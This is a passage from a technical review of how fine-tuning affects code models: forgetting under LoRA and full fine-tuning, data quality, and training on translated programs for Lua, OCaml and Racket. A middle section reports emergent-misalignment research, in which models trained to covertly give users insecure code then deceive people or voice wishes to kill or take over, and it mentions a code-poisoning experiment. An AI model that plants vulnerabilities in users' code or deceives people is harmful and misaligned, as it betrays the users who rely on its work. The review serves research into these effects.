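| | LoRA, rank 16 | 35.8 | 65.2 |

The reasoning average was about 64.5% after the shortest LoRA runs on Python files, which had barely changed the model. Compared with that, full fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens lowered the average by about 10 points, and LoRA at rank 256 lowered it by about 3.

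Part of that gap comes from the LoRA model having learned less. Full fine-tuning reached 21.8% on HumanEval after 4 billion tokens, while LoRA needed 20 billion to reach about the same score. At those points, the reasoning scores were 59.9% for full fine-tuning and 61.7% for LoRA, so at equal skill in Python, LoRA's advantage shrinks to about 2 points. Between 8 and 20 billion tokens, full fine-tuning gained only half a point on HumanEval and lost almost 4 points on reasoning.

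LoRA's advantage is much clearer with the questions and answers, because it forgot less while reaching the same coding score. Full fine-tuning needed eight passes to reach 49.7% on HumanEval, and by then its reasoning score had dropped to 44.6%. LoRA at rank 256 reached the same level in four passes and still scored 63.1% on reasoning. When Biderman and colleagues repeated the experiment with maths problems, the advantage almost disappeared. After 16 passes, the reasoning score was 55.9% with full fine-tuning and 56.7% with LoRA at rank 256.

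None of these tests involves another programming language, so although the experiment shows that training on Python can reduce a model's common sense, we don't know how it affected the model's ability to write Lua. Biderman and colleagues also didn't try a little retraining to restore the lost scores, and some of the loss may be spurious.

### What later work changed about LoRA

Later studies have revised both claims in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, addresses the first, that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning. John Schulman and colleagues fine-tuned newer Llama and Qwen models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized instruction sets, LoRA learned as well and as fast as full fine-tuning. It fell behind when the data exceeded its capacity, as the earlier paper's 20 billion tokens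 of Python presumably did. In some runs, it also fell behind with large training batches, regardless of rank.

LoRA also had to be applied to all the layers, especially the large feed-forward ones. Many earlier users had applied it only to the attention layers. It needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines estimate that a run with 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each supplies at most about 320,000 bits, one per attempt, while a rank-1 correction to an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million parameters. These experiments measured learning, so they don't test the claim about forgetting.

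The evidence for that claim is less consistent. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, but can forget more when the learning rate is high. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), the model still got substantially worse at earlier tasks with ordinary LoRA. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for those tasks reduced the drop by about 4 points.

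The least favourable result comes from translation between human languages. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned models on some languages and tested them on others, which resembles training on Python and testing on Lua. LoRA at rank 8 had no clear advantage over full fine-tuning. The ratio of data to model size mattered more. Models forgot little with about 117,000 sentence pairs, but with 54 million, small translation-only models lost some languages almost completely.

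One study, *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), does test a code model across programming languages. Its team trained Qwen3-8B to write FORM, a small language for symbolic algebra. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights, and trained only 0.5% of the parameters. Python performance on HumanEval went from 63.4% to 62.8%, a difference of one problem. Performance on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 76.5% to 73.9%. With 9,183 questions, that drop is about four standard errors and so probably real. The team did not run full fine-tuning for comparison, so the stable Python score may not be due to LoRA.

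### When the loss improves and the programs get worse

A team training a model on its own code usually tracks the loss or the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity was a poor guide in *HPC-Coder* (2023), which fine-tuned PolyCoder, a 2.7-billion-parameter code model, on 1.6 GB of C and C++ files from scientific and parallel computing. Every 1,000 samples, the team also had the model write programs for 25 problems of the same kind. After about 45,000 samples, the programs began to get worse while perplexity kept improving.

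The team says that forgetting is the likely cause. But the test problems were in C and C++ and came from the field the model was training on, so the model was not losing one language while learning another. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of an existing file, while the test required a complete, working function written from a comment. A model can get better at prediction, for instance by learning the habits of large scientific libraries, and worse at writing working functions. The team stopped at 45,000 samples, where a team watching only the loss would have had no reason to stop. The resulting model was far better than PolyCoder at parallel programs.

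*RAG or Fine-tuning?*, the study of Tencent's code, has the most complete evidence on how such training affects other coding skills. The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and two of DeepSeek-Coder on 120,000 raw internal C++ files, about 400 million tokens, from the division that runs WeChat. On the company's own code, the share of lines the models completed exactly rose from 24.8% to 44.2% on average.

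They then tested the models on general tasks. HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write short Python functions. In CRUX-Eval, the model reads a short program and predicts its output from the input, or the input from the output. The last two columns show translation scores, measured by similarity to a reference answer. Each cell gives the score before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | Predict output | Predict input | C# to Java | Java to C# |
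|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 26.83 → 18.29 | 50.88 → 36.09 | 23.62 → 21.25 | 22.25 → 20.00 | 41.71 → 40.57 | 32.79 → 33.83 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 46.34 → 21.95 | 65.16 → 61.65 | 35.00 → 30.50 | 25.12 → 23.12 | 45.95 → 44.90 | 36.15 → 34.94 |
| Qwen 3B | 49.39 → 40.85 | 67.17 → 64.66 | 39.12 → 36.50 | 30.75 → 28.38 | 47.61 → 47.32 | 37.19 → 36.70 |
| Qwen 7B | 62.20 → 45.73 | 70.43 → 36.09 | 50.12 → 45.63 | 36.00 → 33.38 | 48.00 → 47.52 | 38.92 → 38.11 |
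| DeepSeek 1.3B | 31.10 → 29.27 | 55.89 → 55.39 | 29.88 → 28.25 | 24.75 → 22.62 | 44.80 → 43.93 | 31.22 → 34.57 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 52.44 → 47.56 | 64.91 → 62.16 | 42.12 → 43.38 | 33.38 → 35.38 | 46.24 → 45.88 | 34.29 → 35.33 |
| Average | 44.72 → 33.95 | see below | 36.64 → 34.25 | 28.71 → 27.15 | 45.72 → 45.02 | 35.09 → 35.60 |

The average HumanEval score fell by almost 11 points, a relative drop of 24%, while the prediction score fell by about 2 points and the translation score hardly changed. The 7B Qwen's MBPP score after training looks like a misprint, because it is identical to the 0.5B model's and the printed MBPP average doesn't match the column. Without the 7B model, the average MBPP score fell from 60.8% to 56.0%.

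The 1.5B Qwen's scores make it doubtful that the models forgot how to write code while keeping their ability to understand it. It solved 76 HumanEval problems before training and 36 afterwards, yet lost only 3.5 points on MBPP, which also asks for short Python functions. If it had forgotten how to write Python, both scores should have dropped sharply. More likely, it responds differently to the way HumanEval poses its problems, perhaps by continuing past the end of the function as if it were in the middle of a long file.

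The translation scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a program can still closely resemble the reference when it no longer runs. Even if some of the loss is only apparent, a developer who uses the model in this way still gets worse programs.

The loss is also avoidable in this case. When the researchers left the weights alone and put five similar pieces of company code in the prompt, the models completed 53.8% of lines exactly, more than with fine-tuning. This method is slower because the prompts become about ten times as long.

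Forgetting can also occur within a single skill area. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models to edit existing code made them worse at writing new code.

### Training on the model's own answers

Most of the training described so far in this section uses text written by others. In on-policy training, such as ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has just generated. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools, with dozens of settings for each method. At equal skill in the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept their older abilities almost unchanged. The supervised models lost a good deal of theirs, especially when the new task was maths, where even small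 gains came with sharp losses elsewhere.

To find out why, they looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the method. The best was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's answers have moved from the original's:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the fine-tuned model's probability. The sum is zero if the two agree, and large if the new model gives very low probability to answers that the old one often gave. Shenfeld and colleagues average the sum over prompts from the new task, so computing it requires no old data. This average explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network, and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58% in the small network.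 This is a reason to be cautious about the idea that LoRA protects a model from forgetting simply by changing fewer parameters.

Training on its own correct answers keeps a model close to where it started. Suppose that on some problems a model writes a correct loop 30% of the time, a correct one-line solution 10% of the time, and something wrong the other 60%. If it trains on its own correct answers, both solutions become 2.5 times as likely, so the loop rises to 75% and the one-line solution to 25%. If it trains on a textbook that always uses the one-line solution, that solution has to rise from 10% to 100%. The divergence from the new model to the old is log 2.5, or 0.92, in the first case and log 10, or 2.3, in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, the one produced by keeping only the model's correct samples has the smallest such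 divergence. This version reverses the order of the two models in the formula above, but it predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network.

Reinforcement learning is therefore not essential for preserving old abilities. Plain training on the model's own correct answers preserved them about as well, as did supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. In the small network, supervised labels chosen to minimise the divergence did better than reinforcement learning.

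The evidence on code is thin. None of the three tasks was programming, and HumanEval was only one of six tests of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they can't yet explain why a larger divergence on the new task should disrupt old knowledge.

### Replay of old data

Replay addresses the cause of forgetting most directly, because it puts the old material back into the loss. If one example in five is Lua, a change that makes the model worse at Lua raises the loss, and training corrects it. Zheng and colleagues found that replaying 20% of the old data realigned their model with the old questions. Without old data, the best standard remedy they tried reached 22% accuracy on a test where plain fine-tuning reached 11%. Freezing the model's lowest layers reached 44%, well short of the 96% that brief retraining had recovered in the main experiment.

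For code models, the evidence that replay reduces forgetting is indirect. It comes from comparing the Python versions of Code Llama and CodeGen2.5, which also differ in other ways.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that more pretraining can make small models easier to damage. The study instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. Before tuning, more pretraining always helped. But after tuning, on several tests, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did 2 to 3% worse than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one with half the pretraining. OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

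To study the cause, they pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Models with more pretraining degraded more, both when random noise of a fixed size was added to their weights and when they were fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. One of the fine-tuning sets was StarCoder's Python data, but they measured forgetting by perplexity on web text. Lower learning rates reduced the damage but also limited how much the models could learn.

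This may be relevant to the Tencent results. Qwen2.5-Coder had trained on 5.5 trillion tokens and DeepSeek-Coder on 2 trillion. The Qwen models lost between 8.5 and 24.4 points on HumanEval, while the DeepSeek models lost 1.8 and 4.9. But the pattern does not hold within the Qwen family, where the 0.5B model had by far the most pretraining for its size, yet the 1.5B and 7B models lost a similar or larger share of their scores. The two families also differ in their data and design, and either could explain the gap between them.

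## Wrong, badly written and insecure code in the training set

Tencent's researchers trained models on ordinary company code, and the models got worse at general programming, so even a sound training set can do damage. Faulty code could add to the damage if a model learns to write the same clumsy or insecure code, or if it becomes less able to solve problems. HumanEval scores mostly measure only how well a model solves problems.

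### The same model with and without the faulty functions

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of low-quality training code by fine-tuning the same model twice. The team collected 5.5 million Python functions with English descriptions from The Stack and used 4,413,130 of them for training. Semgrep, a program that searches source code for known bad patterns, flagged 219,723 of the training functions (4.98%), and another 37,253 were not valid Python. The team fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the full set and a second copy on the set without the flagged and invalid functions. Both models then wrote functions for the same 551,641 descriptions, which were not in the training set, and Semgrep checked the results.

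The table also shows the starting model. The last four rows count individual faults and follow from the paper's totals and percentages.

| | Starting model | Tuned on full set | Tuned on cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 39% | 51% | 50% |
| Functions that are not valid Python | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Functions with at least one fault | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Maintainability faults | 27,800 | 47,900 | 13,800 |
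| Bad-practice faults | 28,600 | 18,400 | 4,600 |
| Security faults | 5,100 | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| Correctness faults | 1,100 | 1,900 | 1,300 |

Deleting about 6% of the training set cut the share of faulty functions the model generated from 5.85% to 2.16%. HumanEval scores with and without the deletion differed by about one point, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.688). One description asked for a function that hashes a vehicle's listing number. The model trained on the full set used MD5, which has known weaknesses, and the model trained on the reduced set used SHA-256. Both functions did what was asked.

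The team compared the fault rates with McNemar's test, which considers only the descriptions where one model's function was faulty and the other's was not. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), with an odds ratio of 6.37. In those cases, the model trained on the full set wrote the faulty function 6.37 times as often as the other model, or roughly 24,100 times against 3,800. Across all the descriptions, its odds of writing a faulty function were only about 2.8 times as high.

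So the model picked up faults without losing ability. Even training on the full set, with its faulty code, raised the HumanEval score by 12 points. Some of that gain probably comes from format, since more than 15% of the starting model's functions were not valid Python. That share is surprisingly high for a model pretrained mostly on code.

Copying explains the bad-practice faults better than the maintainability faults. The full training set had between three and four bad-practice faults per 100 functions, such as opening a file without naming its text encoding, and the model's output had about as many. Maintainability faults rose from just over 1 per 100 functions in the data to almost 9 in the output. Most of the increase came from two mistakes, leaving the parentheses off a method call and writing an if-statement whose two branches do the same thing. People rarely make either mistake,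 but the starting model's code already had many maintainability faults. Removing the faulty examples from the training set still cut these faults by 71%, so a few bad examples can apparently strengthen a tendency that a small model already has.

Security faults fell less, by about 45%, and fine-tuning on the full set had hardly changed their number. Much of the insecure code presumably comes from pretraining, and a clean fine-tuning set can weaken that effect but not undo it.

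The experiment provides little evidence about wrong code. Of Semgrep's 686 rules, 582 concern security and only 37 concern correctness, and no such rule can check whether a function returns what its description calls for, so the cleaned set may have contained many functions that do the wrong thing. Semgrep did both the cleaning and the scoring, so the improvement covers only the faults it can detect. The result also comes from one small model, with a single training run on each set.

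Fine-tuning can also make a model's code more secure. In *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on C and C++ files in which programmers had repaired known vulnerabilities. On 52 prompts that invite security mistakes, the share of secure programs from one model, CodeGen2, rose from 56% to 62.4%. Neither model became significantly worse at writing correct code.

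### When tidier training code also gave more correct programs

A second cleaning experiment did find an effect on correctness. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, studied code smells, which are signs of poor design such as unclear names, overlong parameter lists and deeply nested conditions. The SonarQube checker found over 200,000 of them in CodeSearchNet, a standard collection with about 450,000 Python functions. About two thirds of the smells were badly chosen names. Instead of deleting the affected functions, the team had a language model rewrite them.

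They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on the original and the rewritten sets, then counted the smells in 1,000 functions from each model. They also tested whether the models could fill in a missing line so that the program passed its tests. Each cell gives the results for the starting model, the model tuned on the original set and the model tuned on the rewritten set.

| Model | Smells in 1,000 functions | Lines completed correctly (%) |
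|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 / 159 / 62 | 75.0 / 73.1 / 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 137 / 167 / 34 | 73.0 / 66.4 / 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 / 154 / 26 | 81.6 / 78.7 / 88.3 |

All three models wrote more code smells after training on the original set than before, but the increases were modest. If smells occur independently, no single model's increase is distinguishable from chance, and the three combined only barely are. The drop after training on rewritten code is clear. In line completion, models trained on the rewritten set scored 5.8 to 9.6 points higher than those trained on the original, and the standard error of the difference is about 2 points.

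Improta and colleagues saw no such gain in correctness, and several differences could explain why. Their starting model was small and scored poorly, so training on ordinary Python functions improved it. Xue and colleagues started with stronger models, which average GitHub code could more easily make worse. The kinds of fault also differed, and most of the smells involved names and complexity.

The most important difference is probably that a language model wrote the cleaned code. Such code is likely to be closer to what the tuned models would have written, so by the argument in *RL's Razor*, training on it should disturb their older abilities less. It may also have passed on some of the rewriting model's skill. The rewriting broke some programs. In 50 repositories with tests, it preserved the original behaviour in 91.3% of cases, so the cleaned set, though better for training, may well have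 contained more wrong functions than the original.

In *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared five ways to improve training data, which helps to separate the effect of tidier code from the effect of who or what wrote it. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, which specialise in code, and two general-purpose Llama 3.2 models, all with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Using three sets of programming problems, they compared pass@1 for each method with that of a model fine-tuned on the original data. The table shows the average change in percentage points, calculated from the individual scores.

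| Treatment of the training data | All four models | Qwen2.5-Coder | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New solutions from a stronger model | +4.9 | +6.7 | +3.2 |
| Keeping the fifth with the most consistent style | +1.9 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Tidying by fixed rules | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Deleting faulty programs | +1.2 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| Adding reworded copies of programs | +0.4 | +1.1 | −0.4 |

The test sets have 122 to 500 problems, and only the gain from new solutions is clearly larger than chance would explain. A stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote those solutions, and the team kept those that passed tests. Removing unused code and standardising the layout by fixed rules gave about a third of that gain. This fits the idea that much of the benefit in *Clean Code, Better Models* came from the model that did the rewriting.

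Kuang and colleagues conclude that code-specialised models are more sensitive to data quality, but their evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. In the summary, the Qwen models gain 15.1 points from new solutions and 6.3 from selection by style, but the individual scores in the same paper average out to gains of only 6.7 and 1.3. By those scores, the Qwen models gained more than the Llama models from three treatments, the same from tidying, and less from selection.

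### Names, structure and nonsense comments

The readability of training code can matter separately from its correctness, at least when making the code more readable changes how a program is organised. In *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite solutions to competition problems, first giving variables descriptive names and then splitting each program into small helper functions. Tests confirmed that each rewritten program still behaved like the original.

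The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama on each version. On introductory problems, pass@1 was 18.7% with the original programs, 19.2% with better names and 22.7% with helper functions as well. GPT-3.5 wrote both rewritten versions, so its authorship alone doesn't explain the larger gain. Training on 15% of the fully rewritten programs did about as well as training on all the originals. The paper's headline improvement of up to 30% is less solid, since it comes from a harder test where pass@25 rose from 6.4% to 8.3%, or about three more problems out of 165.

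Some of this improvement looks like elicitation. Without fine-tuning, the model solved 14.2% of the introductory problems when its prompt included two worked examples in the original style, and 17.5% with rewritten versions of the same examples. Two examples can't have taught it much about algorithms. The benefit of fine-tuning on rewritten code also shrank with more attempts, from a relative gain of 21% at pass@1 to 6% at pass@25. The model trained on the original programs could often solve the same problems, but less reliably.

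Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of damaging good training code. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 programming requests and answers, after replacing variable names with numbered placeholders, shuffling the comments, adding absurd ones or deleting all the whitespace. Damage to the code's structure reduced performance more than misleading names or comments did, especially in maths and programming. Models trained on code with false or nonsensical comments often did about as well as models trained on the intact version.

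This robustness may not extend to writing programs that work. Another language model graded the generated code on a scale from 1 to 10, partly because the small models trained on spoiled code often failed to produce code that ran. Such a grader can give a decent mark to a program that fails every test.

### Varying the share of wrong answers

None of these experiments controls how many of the training programs are wrong. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) controlled this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on sets of 6,000 examples in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers were correct. They used separate sets for programming, finance, health and law. A language model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 new questions in each field.

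In finance, health and law, performance improved steeply as the share of correct answers in the training data rose from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. In programming it improved more gradually, without an obvious threshold. The paper's abstract says that 10 to 25% incorrect answers "dramatically degrade" performance, but its results section calls the effect insignificant.

The curve's point for 100% correct data is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, and the judge accepted 96% of that model's programming answers. A gap between this point and the model trained on 90% correct answers could come from the remaining wrong answers or from fine-tuning itself. A model fine-tuned only on correct answers would have shown which. An automated judge graded the answers without tests, so the curve is at best a rough guide to how many generated programs would work.

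Training on wrong solutions can even work better than training on correct ones. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to write solutions to competition problems, and ran the tests on each. It then fine-tuned one model on 151,251 solutions that failed and another on the same number that passed. The model trained on failed solutions scored 52.3 on one measure, against 47.0 for the model trained on passing solutions, and 15.53 against 15.34 on another.

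The researchers found that the failed solutions came from harder problems. A long attempt at a hard problem can contain many useful steps and go wrong only in one special case, while a correct solution to an easy problem may teach a capable model very little. Because the solutions differed in both correctness and difficulty, we can't tell whether correct solutions to the same hard problems would have been better still. The comparison does show that failing a test is a poor measure of how harmful a training example is. Training on carelessly or deliberately wrong answers could have quite different effects.

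There is some evidence that small amounts of vulnerable code have an outsized effect. Improta and colleagues describe an earlier poisoning experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues, with fewer than 700 training functions, in which the rate of vulnerable output grew more than proportionally with the rate of vulnerable code in the training data. But that experiment inserted a few hundred examples to simulate an attack, and its result may not hold for training sets of millions of ordinary functions.

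The results are hard to combine because the experiments differ in many ways at once. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on training data and generated code and found that few isolate one property of the data while keeping the model and how it is used constant.

### Insecure code and harmful answers to other questions

Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause harm beyond copied vulnerabilities. In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and gives no warning. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers that expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world.

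Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. The rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

Betley's team also trained control models on either secure code or insecure code presented as educational. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect appeared in neither case. The second control shows that training on insecure code is not enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on the assistant covertly giving insecure code to someone who has not asked for it.

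Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, fine-tuning each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 sentence openings, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 the most benign. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

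GPT-4o showed the effect again, most strongly on questions about deception. The effect was much less common among the open models. The table lists the five that showed it in at least one of two training runs, and how many points lower the insecure version scored than the secure one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
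| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base model | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B, base model | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, showed no consistent sign of it. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models (r = 0.67). Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at about 200 billion parameters.

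Other results don't fit a simple threshold. Betley's team found one of their strongest effects in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but Chua and colleagues, whom Schreiber and Goldstein cite, found none after training the similarly sized Qwen3-32B on insecure code. One difference is that the Qwen2.5 model specialises in code, which might make it more sensitive to what the code implies, but comparing two models isn't enough to establish this.

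*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that all eight open models it tested, including one with 31 billion parameters, were more deceptive after fine-tuning. The experiments used several training sets, and the models gave deceptive answers 46 to 70% of the time even before fine-tuning.

In the large models, the effect appears late in training. By step 8 of 40, after roughly 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. Its other answers were not yet measurably worse than those of the secure version, but they deteriorated sharply afterwards. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the trained skill. With GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment. So a model can learn to write insecure code without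 the broader change, which suggests the two are separate effects of the same data.

These tests measure how readily a model writes insecure code, not whether it can still solve programming problems. Some results suggest general damage. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the share of coherent answers fell in all eight models, by as much as 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. The fall did not track the rise in misalignment, and the team regards it as a side effect of fine-tuning. When many answers are incoherent, the misalignment rate is based on fewer answers, which may be unrepresentative.

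### A character from pretraining, or weaker safety training

After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o expressed a desire for power over people, possibly because it had learned in pretraining to imitate many sorts of character, including malicious ones. The code examples are unlikely to have taught this desire directly, because they contained nothing about power. But someone who hides a security hole in code for a trusting user is probably malicious, so training on such answers would make malicious characters more likely in general. Ouyang and colleagues refer to earlier work in which narrow fine-tuning activated "misaligned personas" of this kind.

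This would make emergent misalignment a case of eliciting a latent capability, though an unwelcome one. It accounts for the control with educational code, since a well-meaning teacher might write the same program. It also fits a result cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, in which Dunefsky and Cohan produced broad misalignment by adding a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activations. An intervention that small can hardly contain a new set of values, but it could switch the model to a set it already has.

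Afonin and colleagues put the harmful examples in the prompt instead of training on them. Bad medical and security advice then led to misaligned answers 2 to 17% of the time, but insecure code never did. This result fits less well with the idea that insecure code is a clear sign of a malicious author, since one might then expect a few examples to have some effect.

The other explanation, argued for in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that fine-tuning erodes the safety training added after pretraining. In support, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better behaved deteriorated more (r = −0.60), although they warn that those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. They also cite an analysis by Giordani and colleagues, which found that the internal activations of misaligned models closely resembled those of the base model.

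But erosion alone doesn't easily explain the results for the two base models in the table. They had no safety training to lose, yet in one of its two runs, each gave worse answers after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. This evidence is weak, because neither model showed a significant difference in the other run. The explanations are also compatible, since safety training may work largely by making the malicious characters less likely.

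If the good behaviour is still in the model, a small amount of good data should be enough to protect or restore it. When Zheng and colleagues trained away a chat model's refusals, ten examples of refusing brought them back. Ouyang and colleagues have suggestive evidence for code, where incorrect programming data left GPT-4o's moral answers unaffected even when only 10% of the programs were correct. The correct programs may have protected the model, or the incorrect ones may have looked clumsy rather than malicious.

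Suppressing harmful answers doesn't necessarily remove what produces them. Tan and colleagues lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate of misaligned answers from about 20% to about 3% by changing the training data, but Schreiber and Goldstein note that targeted prompts could still bring much of the behaviour back.

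## Scraped code against tested translations in Lua, OCaml and Racket

Improta and colleagues could delete more than 250,000 Python functions and still have over four million to train on. People training models on low-resource languages can't filter as heavily because they have little code to begin with. Cassano and colleagues tried two ways around the shortage with StarCoderBase. Extra training on code already collected from GitHub had almost no effect. Their second method, MultiPL-T, had the model translate Python programs into the target language, then trained it on the translations that passed tests. This nearly doubled the Racket score and almost tripled the OCaml score.

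### Three more passes over the scraped files

BigCode made StarCoder by training StarCoderBase for about two more passes over its Python files. Cassano and colleagues tried the same method on rarer languages, using the 1-billion-parameter StarCoderBase, which had the same training data as the 15B version. They trained separate copies for three more passes over all the Lua, OCaml and Scheme in The Stack, using the Scheme to try to improve Racket. Scores in OCaml and Racket rose by barely a point, and the Lua score fell. When the team limited the scraped code to about the amount it later had in translations, the Racket score fell too.

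The third copy trained on Scheme because The Stack's Racket section is mostly documentation. The list of file extensions used to collect it accidentally left out .rkt, the usual one for Racket programs. StarCoderBase had therefore seen very little real Racket under that label. Racket descends from Scheme and shares much of its syntax, but it has many library functions of its own. The experiment suggests that training on more Scheme does little to improve a model's Racket, but it didn't test whether a good collection of real Racket would have helped.

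The more likely explanation for the results in Lua and OCaml is that StarCoderBase had already trained on all of this code, so another pass had little to add. Mislabelled files can't explain these results. *Agnostics* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for less common languages, cites them alongside work by Orlanski and colleagues, who gave rare languages a larger share of the pretraining data and got only small improvements.

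### Turning Python functions into tested OCaml

MultiPL-T starts from the 22.3 million Python functions in The Stack, of which about 5.4 million have a comment describing what they do. The team kept those that returned a value, used only Python's standard library and passed an automatic type check, which left 459,280. It then dropped unfinished functions and any that matched a benchmark problem.

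StarCoderBase-15B wrote five sets of tests for each of the remaining 432,361 functions. The team ran every test on the original Python and discarded the tests that failed. If all of a function's tests failed, the team discarded the function too, since its code might not match its comment. Finally, the team kept only the functions whose tests ran at least 90% of their lines, which left 133,168.

The same model then translated the functions. For example, the OCaml prompt for a function that sorts a list in descending order contained the description, the function's first line with OCaml types, and the original Python code in a comment. The model completed the function 50 times at a high temperature.

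The small MultiPL-E compilers, not the model, translated the tests by fixed rules, so a model with poor OCaml could not introduce errors into them. For example, a Python test that checks whether [3, 2, 4] sorts to [4, 3, 2] became the same check in OCaml, with semicolons separating the list elements. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) still translates tests this way, now into 24 languages, because a test converted by rule is as reliable as the Python original.

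Cassano and colleagues kept only programs that passed all their tests. In Lua, 1.4 million of at most 6.7 million attempts passed, and removing near-copies left 48,194. The 1B model scored about the same after training on this smaller set as on the larger one (17.3% against 17.1%), and training took less than half an hour instead of 12 hours. The sets for the other languages range from 37,592 programs in R to 45,000 in Julia. The team also deleted the Python code from the comments, so each training example pairs a description and a first line with a working function. Generating the data took about 10,000 hours of processor time, nearly three times as much as all the fine-tuning.

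### Gains in five languages and four model sizes

The team fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each language. The table shows pass@1 on MultiPL-E, as a percentage, before and after fine-tuning. The two larger models are versions of Code Llama.

| Model | OCaml | Racket | R | Julia | Lua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 1B | 1.5 → 9.7 | 4.7 → 11.3 | 5.4 → 8.9 | 11.3 → 15.6 | 12.1 → 17.3 |
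| StarCoderBase 15B | 6.9 → 19.9 | 11.8 → 21.0 | 10.2 → 17.3 | 21.1 → 35.2 | 26.6 → 31.0 |
| Code Llama 34B | 18.3 → 27.4 | 15.9 → 29.1 | 18.2 → 25.5 | 31.8 → 43.5 | 38.1 → 43.9 |
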